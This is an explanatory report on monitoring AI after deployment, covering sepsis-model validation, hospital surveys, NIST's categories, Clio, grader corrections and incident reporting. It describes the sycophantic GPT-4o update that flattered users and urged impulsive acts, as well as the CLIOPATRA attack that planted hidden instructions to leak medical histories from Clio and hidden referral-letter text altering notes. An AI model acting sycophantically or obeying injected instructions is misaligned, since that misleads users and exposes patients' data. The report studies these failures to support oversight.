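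When a hospital reports "no significant decline" in the tool's performance among pregnant patients, its board should ask how large a decline the data could have detected. The tool may have gone from missing one case in five to missing two in five without anyone being able to prove it. Waiting for statistical proof in a group that small would be a mistake. If a midwife reports three missed cases in a month, that is enough reason to read the records straight away.

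The vendor can test small groups much more easily than a single hospital can, because it can pool data from its customers. Fifty hospitals of this size would reach 21,800 admissions in about five weeks. Pooled testing would detect a fault that affects pregnant patients everywhere, but it cannot show whether the tool has failed at one hospital. Hospitals could ask for pooled testing in their contracts.

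### When the right answer comes late, or never

All these calculations require knowing which patients actually had sepsis. Engineers call this kind of information ground truth, and it often takes time to obtain. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, its error rate can't be calculated until at least 30 days after the predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well the model predicts five-day survival. A fall in five-day accuracy would be an early warning, though not proof, that the 30-day predictions had got worse.

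For sepsis, the ground truth may never become available. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. They usually infer the suspicion from records of antibiotics and a laboratory culture of blood or another body fluid. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected has neither, so researchers do not count him as a case or count a tool's failure to warn about him as an error.

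Successful alerts can mislead a retrained model, and they also distort the hospital's measurements of the tool. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the tool correctly warns about 80. Doctors treat all 80 early, and 40 of them never develop it. The records now show 60 cases of sepsis, of which the tool caught 40. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 67% instead of 80%, as if the tool had declined. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) notes that this bias grows as a model gets better at improving patients' outcomes.

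Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. A nurse who sees an alert may call a doctor, who orders a blood culture and antibiotics to be safe. Under the usual reading of Sepsis-3, those orders can help get an ambiguous case recorded as sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. The hospital cannot assume that the biases cancel out unless it knows the size of each.

One remedy is to hide the tool's output for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy on them. This is in effect a permanent randomised trial and gives a fair estimate, but once staff rely on the tool, hiding a warning could lead to a patient's death. Hiding the output is easier to justify before launch, when the hospital can run the tool silently on every patient without taking help away from anyone. It could do the same with each major update. After launch, doctors could review a sample of records without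 seeing the score and judge whether each patient was becoming septic when the alert came. This is slow, and doctors will sometimes disagree, but it avoids treating an antibiotic order as proof of sepsis.

### Getting more from fewer labels

Labels, or recorded correct answers, are expensive because they take doctors' time. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should choose carefully which records to label and use tests with known error rates instead of occasional manual checks.

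Suppose 1,000 patients had no alert last month, and doctors have time to review 100 of their records. A random sample may include only a few missed sepsis cases. A data analyst could instead pick out the 50 patients who later needed antibiotics or a blood test for sepsis. The doctors review those 50, plus 50 of the other 950, and find 12 missed cases in the first set and one in the second. Each record in the second set represents 19 patients, so the estimate is 12 + 19 = 31 missed cases. Without this weighting, 13 cases in 100 records would give an estimate of 130 in 1,000. The weighted estimate is uncertain, since one more case in the second set would raise it to 50.

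Dolin and colleagues describe more advanced methods that use a model's uncertainty to choose which patients to label. They also discuss surrogate labels, such as billing codes or laboratory results, which cost almost nothing but may be wrong. Finally, they propose recording whether each prediction was correct and testing whether the errors have become concentrated among certain patients, even if the overall error rate has not changed.

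Their test for a decline checks whether performance has fallen by more than a stated amount. Their tests for data drift have no such tolerance, so in a large population they can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that if the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Hospitals need a tolerance for drift too, or their analysts will spend their time investigating trivial differences.

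Dolin and colleagues object to replacing this work with continual retraining, because it needs frequent labels and may fit the model to random fluctuations. They also object that it leaves no fixed version of the model to investigate, which is decisive for accountability.

This position paper does not test its proposed system in a hospital, and it does not cover generative AI. It describes detecting a gradual decline in performance for a small group of patients as an open problem.

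### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published the best-known outside check of a deployed medical model. It was an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used. The team tested the model that Michigan switched off, which hundreds of US hospitals already had.

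The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a patient as septic if she met federal surveillance criteria, or if she had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. By this definition, 2,552 stays, about 7%, involved sepsis. They then checked how the model would have performed if it had sent alerts at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

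| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An early warning could most help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of them, one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

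The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from differences in ground truth. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic took its cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. But the Michigan definition is better for judging an early-warning tool,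 because a warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is no use to the patient.

Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before launch (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic said the researchers' threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward staff fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

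Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alerts, and the 183 patients matter. But a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every possible threshold.

Later research mostly supported the Michigan team's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before their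 treatment began. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

Epic released a new version in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3 as its definition of sepsis. The study was not the only cause of these changes. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that work on the new model began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

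Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. But when each site set its threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss far more patients than it expected, even with the same software. Each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients before launch, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

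The results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point during their stay. But the model produces a score every 15 minutes, and only about 2% of the high scores came within four hours of sepsis starting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many researchers evaluate such models only by patient. A nurse who has to answer repeated alerts would care more about the 2% figure. A model card should therefore state which kind of figure it reports.

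The new study also has the label problem, because doctors saw the alerts before they ordered the tests that defined sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. The inflation may be small, because the hospitals had already used the older model's alerts and the study found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch. The study did not measure whether the new model saves lives.

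### How far hospitals monitor their AI

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI connected to their patient records. Of those, 79% said they monitored or evaluated models after deployment, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know.

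These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. About half of those invited responded, and the respondent was typically the chief information officer, who has some reason to give a good impression. The published results do not distinguish a hospital that keeps monthly charts for every ward from one that looked at a model once. But checks for accuracy and bias did become more thorough. The share of hospitals checking all or most models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

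Developers appear to plan for monitoring less often than hospitals say they do it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Someone may still monitor a tool that lacks a plan, but the hospital has to work out what to measure.

The Epic case also suggests that evidence of poor performance spreads slowly. According to Epic's figures in the 2026 study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new sepsis model by August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original. Some may have good reason to keep it, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, but a hospital cannot know whether the model performs that well on its own patients without testing it on them.

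Smaller hospitals will find such tests hardest. Chang and colleagues found that medium and large hospitals, and those in a larger system, were more likely to check models locally. A small independent hospital has fewer analysts, and because it sees fewer sepsis cases, it would also wait longest for a clear result. It would do better to pool its counts with similar hospitals, or to insist that the vendor test the model on the hospital's own patients.

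When the survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating these models, three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems than a single reviewer would, but an analyst who sees the running total pass its limit needs to know which of them can switch the tool off.

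## Monitoring general-purpose models in use

A hospital can count the cases a sepsis score misses because the score is used only to flag sepsis. A language model that writes clinical notes in the same hospital has no such fixed task. Its developer may also sell it to law firms and schools, and offer it to the public as a chatbot. A single error rate for all these uses would count a made-up fever in a patient's notes together with a clumsy poem, and would change whenever people asked for different things.

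The developer can't know in advance who the users will be. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. A wrong drug dose in an answer matters far more to someone caring for a sick parent than to a novelist.

The developer also can't easily see what its customers do with the model. The company behind the note-writing model might count the sepsis vendor's requests, but it wouldn't learn whether a nurse believed a note or what happened to the patient. The hospital knows what happens on its own wards, but not whether other hospitals have found the same fault.

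### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, collects the views of people who face these problems. Rao and colleagues held two small workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal officials and one with 26 outside experts, and then a larger one with 157 people. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. They sorted what people said and wrote into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table gives an invented example for the note-writing feature.

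| Category | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Compare a sample of notes with the patients' records |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Count outages and late notes |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Watch how nurses use the notes |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Test whether text hidden in a referral letter can alter a note |
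| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Check that patient data goes only where the contract allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help or harm people widely? | Compare late treatment across all the hospitals that use it |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other.

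Participants' most basic complaint was that they had no trusted methods. They lacked standards to monitor against, did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and were often unsure what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. They also did not know where to report problems. There are established channels for reporting security flaws, but there may be none for reporting a model that starts giving strange advice. Logs were also scattered, and some employers could not tell which AI services their staff were using on personal accounts.

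Costs and incentives can also discourage monitoring and disclosure. One participant said developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Monitoring needs computing power and skilled staff, and long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check. Companies may also prefer to withhold facts that would help the public but embarrass the company.

The report is a survey of expert opinion. Staff took notes at unrecorded meetings, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. NIST chose whom to invite to the small workshops, and its experts picked the papers the search started from. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, so a hospital could use the report to find gaps in its monitoring plan but not to choose a tool. In *New Report*, the notice announcing the report, NIST asks for comments on how best to support people who do this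 work.

### Sorting conversations into categories

A developer that runs a chatbot can find out what people use it for. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, took about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and picked one message from each. After software removed personal details, a language model assigned each message to categories such as translation, computer programming or health, and the researchers saw only those categories. The model also used up to ten earlier messages as context, because a request like "10 more" makes no sense alone.

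The sample limits what such a study can reveal about harm. This one excluded business accounts, banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who had not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. These exclusions helped protect users' privacy, but children and banned users are among the most important groups for safety monitoring.

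Small percentages can also mislead readers about how many messages are involved. In the sample, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. If that share held in June 2025, when people sent 2.6 billion messages a day, about 50 million of them were on those topics.

The accuracy of the categories is hard to judge, because people disagree about them too. Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's categories with those chosen by human judges on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used only 149 conversations, according to a critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the human judges' agreement with one another was 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on whether the user was satisfied. The study's finding that satisfied users outnumbered dissatisfied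 ones by more than four to one deserves little weight, both because the judges agreed so little and because a satisfied user may have received a wrong answer.

OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. It still leaves out use by organisations, so a hospital's notes would not appear in it.

### Clio and its limits

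Fixed categories can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find unexpected patterns in conversations with its model, Claude. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
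4. A second model gives each remaining group a title and a short description.
5. Another check removes any description that contains private information.

An analyst can then browse the groups without reading a conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of real conversations cover several topics, though the tool gives each only one description. The appendix also warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to judgements about how Claude behaved or how a user felt.

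Clio has helped Anthropic find organised abuse. It revealed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. For this kind of work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

The tool also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the software that flags harmful conversations. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group requesting novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged harmless talk about monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. Because these comparisons relied on Claude's own ratings of which conversations were worrying, they gave investigators good leads but not precise error rates.

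Clio is least helpful for measuring how often harm occurs, which is probably what a regulator would ask. Its instructions slightly favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find fault when asked to. In Anthropic's examples, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore tells researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is. Clio may also miss a single disastrous misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

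Until recently, only Anthropic's staff could choose the questions for its research on how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations it studied. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other control over the findings. It altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study.

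This pilot is an improvement on a company studying itself, but Anthropic chose the three teams, left out business customers, and can end the arrangement at any time. It also found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The teams had to test their questions on WildChat, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where nobody could read the conversations to catch such mistakes.

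Clio's privacy protections are also still disputed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. They planted messages that Clio would group with a target's conversation and hid instructions in them to reveal what the target had said. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases.

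Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because an attacker would have to plant messages without knowing when the company would draw the sample or what the researchers would ask. Privacy testers from Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's results and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not adequately consider attackers who plant messages. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, but auditors can't show that an attack would fail if they treat it as unrealistic.

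Differential privacy may be a safer approach. It puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. *SHIP* (2026) attempts this, though so far on public and artificial data.

### Models that grade other models

Knowing what people ask for doesn't show whether the answers are good. The hospital can't check every sepsis note against the patient's record by hand, so it might use another language model to look for invented findings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most people who use such graders either treat their results as the truth or apply rough corrections.

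That can produce badly wrong figures, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose 100 of 10,000 notes, or 1%, contain an invented finding, and the grader flags 90% of the bad notes but also 5% of the good ones. It flags 90 bad notes and 495 good ones, so the hospital's dashboard shows a rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the dashboard would show 6.7%, and few people would notice the increase.

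Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that statisticians developed for medical screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%.

To use the formula, the hospital needs doctors to label a sample of notes so it can estimate how often the grader is wrong. When bad notes are rare, a small error in that estimate can change the result a lot. If the hospital estimated the false-alarm rate at 4% when it was really 5%, the formula would put the share of bad notes at 2.2%, more than twice the true share. An estimate of 6% would give a negative number of bad notes. Doctors would have to read about 1,800 good notes to estimate the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point.

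Grading more notes would not solve this. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that a larger sample reduces random error but not the grader's systematic errors, whether the answers come from a test or from live use.

Updates can also make the grader's results misleading. If a new version writes longer notes, the grader might flag more good ones, so the notes would seem worse even if they had improved. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that applying the same corrections to two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The hospital should therefore label a fresh sample after every update.

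When errors are rare, a grader is more useful for choosing which notes people should read. In the example, doctors who checked the 585 flagged notes would find 90 of the 100 bad ones without reading the other 9,415. They should still read a random sample of the unflagged notes, since the remaining ten bad ones might share a fault the grader can't detect.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

User feedback costs less than a doctor's time, but workshop participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Positive feedback can also mislead a developer, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

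The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

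Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked for safety problems, and had its own experts talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The automated test results were generally good, and the users liked the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response.

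The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on users' ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ones. A flattering model will score well on almost any measure of user satisfaction, including those in the ChatGPT study.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was fast, and the whole episode lasted about five days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

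OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B test looks good. This last promise matters most, because its experts had noticed something that did not show up in the numbers. OpenAI's explanation was unusually candid, but the company chose which questions to answer, and it did not say how many conversations had gone wrong or estimate the harm.

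### Watching people use the system

Field studies observe a system in its ordinary setting to find out what people do after reading an answer, which ratings and conversation records don't show. A researcher might spend a month on the hospital's wards, record which notes the nurses read, and see whether a wrong note delays a call to a doctor. This takes a lot of time to cover a few cases, and nurses may be more careful when somebody is watching. Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on such studies. One participant complained that approval can take months even for research that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

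Researchers can also ask users for their conversations, so they don't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analyses ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people agreed to share, for payment, through a data company. However, people who sell their chat histories may not be typical users, and they can withhold conversations that embarrass them.

METR's part of the Anthropic pilot combined the two kinds of evidence. It used Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and found that such estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers. The work is preliminary, but it is sensible to use a small, careful study to check a much larger set of records.

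### Sharing information along the supply chain

If nurses find fevers in the notes that patients never had, the hospital can tell the vendor, the vendor can tell the model's developer, and the developer can warn its other customers. Rao and colleagues found little such reporting. Participants weren't sure what to report or to whom, and no central body collects the reports.

Merlin Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments gather and connect information on how people use models and the applications built on them, and on the incidents and wider effects that follow. The value lies in connecting this information. For example, when hospitals use an application built on a model, the developer knows which model version was running, the vendor knows which hospitals had it, and the hospitals know which patients were treated late. A health ministry with all three records could see whether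 delays rose wherever a particular version went into use. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, has also pressed developers to share more about what happens after release.

Its researchers Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya blame what Rao and colleagues quote as a "race to the bottom" on competition for market share and users' attention. Developers also worry that publishing information could compromise privacy, expose trade secrets, let competitors learn about their customers from usage figures, or give someone grounds to sue.

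The hospital could avoid most of the privacy problem by sharing counts instead of patient records. It could report, for example, that it checked 500 notes from a given version and found six invented findings. Trade secrets are a fair reason not to publish everything, but a regulator can receive information in confidence. Fear of lawsuits is the weakest of these arguments, since much of the purpose of accountability is to make companies answer for harm, but it helps explain why so few of them volunteer the information.

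### Models that anyone can download

All of this is harder with an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. When people run the model on their own computers, the developer receives no conversations or ratings from them and has no accounts to suspend. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update from every user in about a day, but the developer of a downloaded model can't make anyone install a corrected version after publishing it.

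Users can also retrain such a model and remove its safeguards. One workshop participant warned that people can use retrained models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for it. Developers can still count downloads and invite reports, and a cloud company that hosts the model for customers can monitor its own service, but these methods do not cover people who use the model privately.

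For a hospital, an open-weight model also has advantages. Patients' records can stay in the building, and the model changes only when the hospital or its vendor installs a new version. But the hospital and its vendor have to do all the monitoring themselves. If another hospital discovers that the same model reports fevers that patients did not have, they may never hear about it unless the hospitals have agreed to tell each other.

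## From warning to correction: complaints, incidents and withdrawal

After someone notices a fault, the organisation still has to judge how serious it is, limit the harm, find the cause and check the repair. Suppose a midwife reports that the sepsis tool gave no alert for a feverish, confused woman on her ward. The midwife called a doctor anyway, and the woman recovered. The hospital could mishandle this report in several ways over the next few weeks.

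### Judging how urgent a report is

The report may reach only the ward manager. A family writes to the complaints office about a similar case, and the vendor's helpdesk files a doctor's phone call as a user query. Each recipient knows about only one case and may put it down to bad luck. A single register would connect the cases if every entry recorded the date, the ward and the version of the tool.

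The hospital then sorts reports by urgency, which is called triage. It might use limits like these:

| Report | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient died or suffered serious harm, and the tool may have contributed | A senior doctor decides within an hour whether to suspend the tool on that ward |
| Two missed cases on one ward in 30 days, or an alarm from the monthly chart | The data team reads the records within a day |
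| One wrong result that harmed nobody | The data team reviews it within a week |
| A confusing screen or note | The vendor receives it in a monthly list |

The midwife's report alone belongs in the third row. If the family's complaint concerns the same ward and month, the two together belong in the second row. The hospital should set the limits before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the people who chose the tool have a motive to treat each new case as an exception.

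An alarm also needs a specific person to answer it. If four groups at a hospital share responsibility for the tool, an email sent to all of them on a Friday night may go unanswered until Monday because each group expects another to reply. The hospital should put one person on call and have its software phone a deputy if that person does not respond within 20 minutes. It could easily test this arrangement with a practice alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

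### Limiting the harm

The midwife has already taken the mildest interim measure by overriding the tool, but that protected only one patient. The hospital could also restrict the tool by hiding its scores on the maternity ward, roll it back to an earlier version, or shut it down everywhere.

Rollback can be quick, and OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it ran the model itself. The hospital can roll back only if the vendor kept the old version and that version still works with the current records system. Rollback also won't help if the old version had the same fault, which is likely here because the vendor had so few records from pregnant patients.

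Interim measures can easily become permanent. A banner telling midwives to use the score with caution costs almost nothing, so the vendor feels little pressure to fix the model, and the midwives soon stop reading the banner. Every interim measure should have an end date, when a named manager must lift it or explain to the patient safety committee why it is still needed.

### Evidence, notice and cause

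A repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the vendor corrects its software, nobody may be able to run the faulty version again. Before anyone changes the tool, the hospital should copy the logs and settings, stop any automatic deletion, and ask the vendor to keep the old version.

The hospital should warn staff at once, but it also needs to find patients the tool has already failed. It should search the records of every woman the tool scored on the ward, not only those whose families complained. If some of these women need follow-up care, the hospital should not wait until the investigation ends, even if lawyers advise waiting.

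Reviewers should keep tracing causes until they reach something the hospital can change. The tool gave the woman a low score because the vendor trained it on few pregnant patients. The hospital used it on the maternity ward because nobody had compared the model card with the list of wards. The fault then continued because nobody with authority received the data team's figures. If reviewers stop at the training data, the result may be a better model, but the hospital will buy its next tool just as carelessly. Blaming the nurse on duty will improve neither the model nor how the hospital buys its tools.

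### Testing the repair

The hospital could rerun the corrected tool on the cases that the old version missed. Success would prove little if the vendor had used those records to retrain the model, so new cases are better evidence. In the vendor's original test, the tool missed 20 of 50 sepsis cases among women under 40, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 54% for the miss rate. If the corrected version misses five of 50 new cases, the interval is about 4% to 21%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. One maternity ward might take years to see 50 cases, so the vendor would have to collect them from its other customers.

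The test should also cover other patients and count false alarms, since a vendor can catch more cases among young women just by lowering the alert threshold. Even after a good result, the data team should watch the ward more closely than usual for several months.

### Appeals, and why complaints undercount harm

Appeals can correct individual decisions and reveal faults in the system. Suppose an AI system in a welfare office refuses 1,000 applications, 50 people appeal, and 30 of them win. The office has corrected 30 decisions and learned that at least 3% of the refusals were wrong. It can't conclude that 60% were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 20 of the 30 were seasonal workers whose summer wages the system had treated as year-round income, the office can search the other 950 refusals for the same mistake and pay the people affected without waiting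 for them to appeal.

An appeal is worth little if the reviewer just runs the same system again. The reviewer needs the original information, the authority to change the decision and enough time to think about it. Speed matters too, because a family that wins a food payment after five months has gone without it in the meantime.

Most people who suffer harm never complain. To do so, they would have to know that an organisation had used AI, suspect the AI was wrong, find out where to complain and believe it was worth the trouble. A California State Assembly document on driverless cars quotes an observation that many people would not think to call 911 when one fails.

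Complaint counts can also mislead a hospital about where most errors occur. Suppose the sepsis tool misses 20 cases on the surgical ward and 40 on the maternity ward. If half the surgical families complain but only one in ten maternity families does, the hospital receives ten complaints from surgery and four from maternity, so the ward with twice as many errors looks safer. Complaints help the hospital discover kinds of failure, but it has to review a sample of records to learn how common each kind is.

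### Incident databases and their definitions

Public databases collect cases from many organisations. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives figures for two of them in 2025. The AI Incident Database, a research project, had compiled reports on 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents. A mostly automated tracker run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was adding about 330 incident reports a month. The first figure counts incidents and the second counts reports, so neither measures how much harm AI causes.

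Both databases depend heavily on news reports. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably be included, but a sepsis case that an AI system misses won't be if staff attribute the harm to the illness. The databases also don't record how often people use each system without trouble, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them. A developer can still use them to check whether a planned product resembles one that has already failed. MITRE, a US non-profit, opened a site where companies can report attacks on AI systems in confidence. This may bring in cases that journalists never hear about, but the public can't see them.

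Definitions of an incident also vary. The working definition for AI malfunctions in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) requires that the system caused harm, so the midwife's case might not count, because her patient recovered. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident, and the tool's weakness on the maternity ward would fit. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers of the most capable models write down before release why a model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, even if it hurt nobody, and the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours.

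Defining an incident as an event that caused harm keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes near misses, which warn an organisation of a problem before it causes harm. A hospital should record near misses internally whatever definition its regulator uses.

### Reporting flaws in general-purpose models

One flaw in a general-purpose model may affect many products. Suppose a security researcher discovers that hidden text in a referral letter makes the hospital's note-writing model leave out a symptom. The same trick may work on other companies' models, and the researcher would have to find and fill in a separate form to report it to each company.

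In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a coordinated system that would accept reports of every kind of flaw, whether or not it had caused harm. They have since built one, called FLARE-AI, after surveying 12 existing systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

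A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. A short report has six required fields, and a full one has up to 30. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. People who have child sexual abuse material are instead directed to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting it may be a crime.

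Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of the reporting system on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. Recipients do not have to fix the flaws reported to them. The team also wants legal protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith, which a better form cannot provide. The system should make reports quicker to write, and it would make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody had told it about a flaw.

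### What NIST heard from 400 participants

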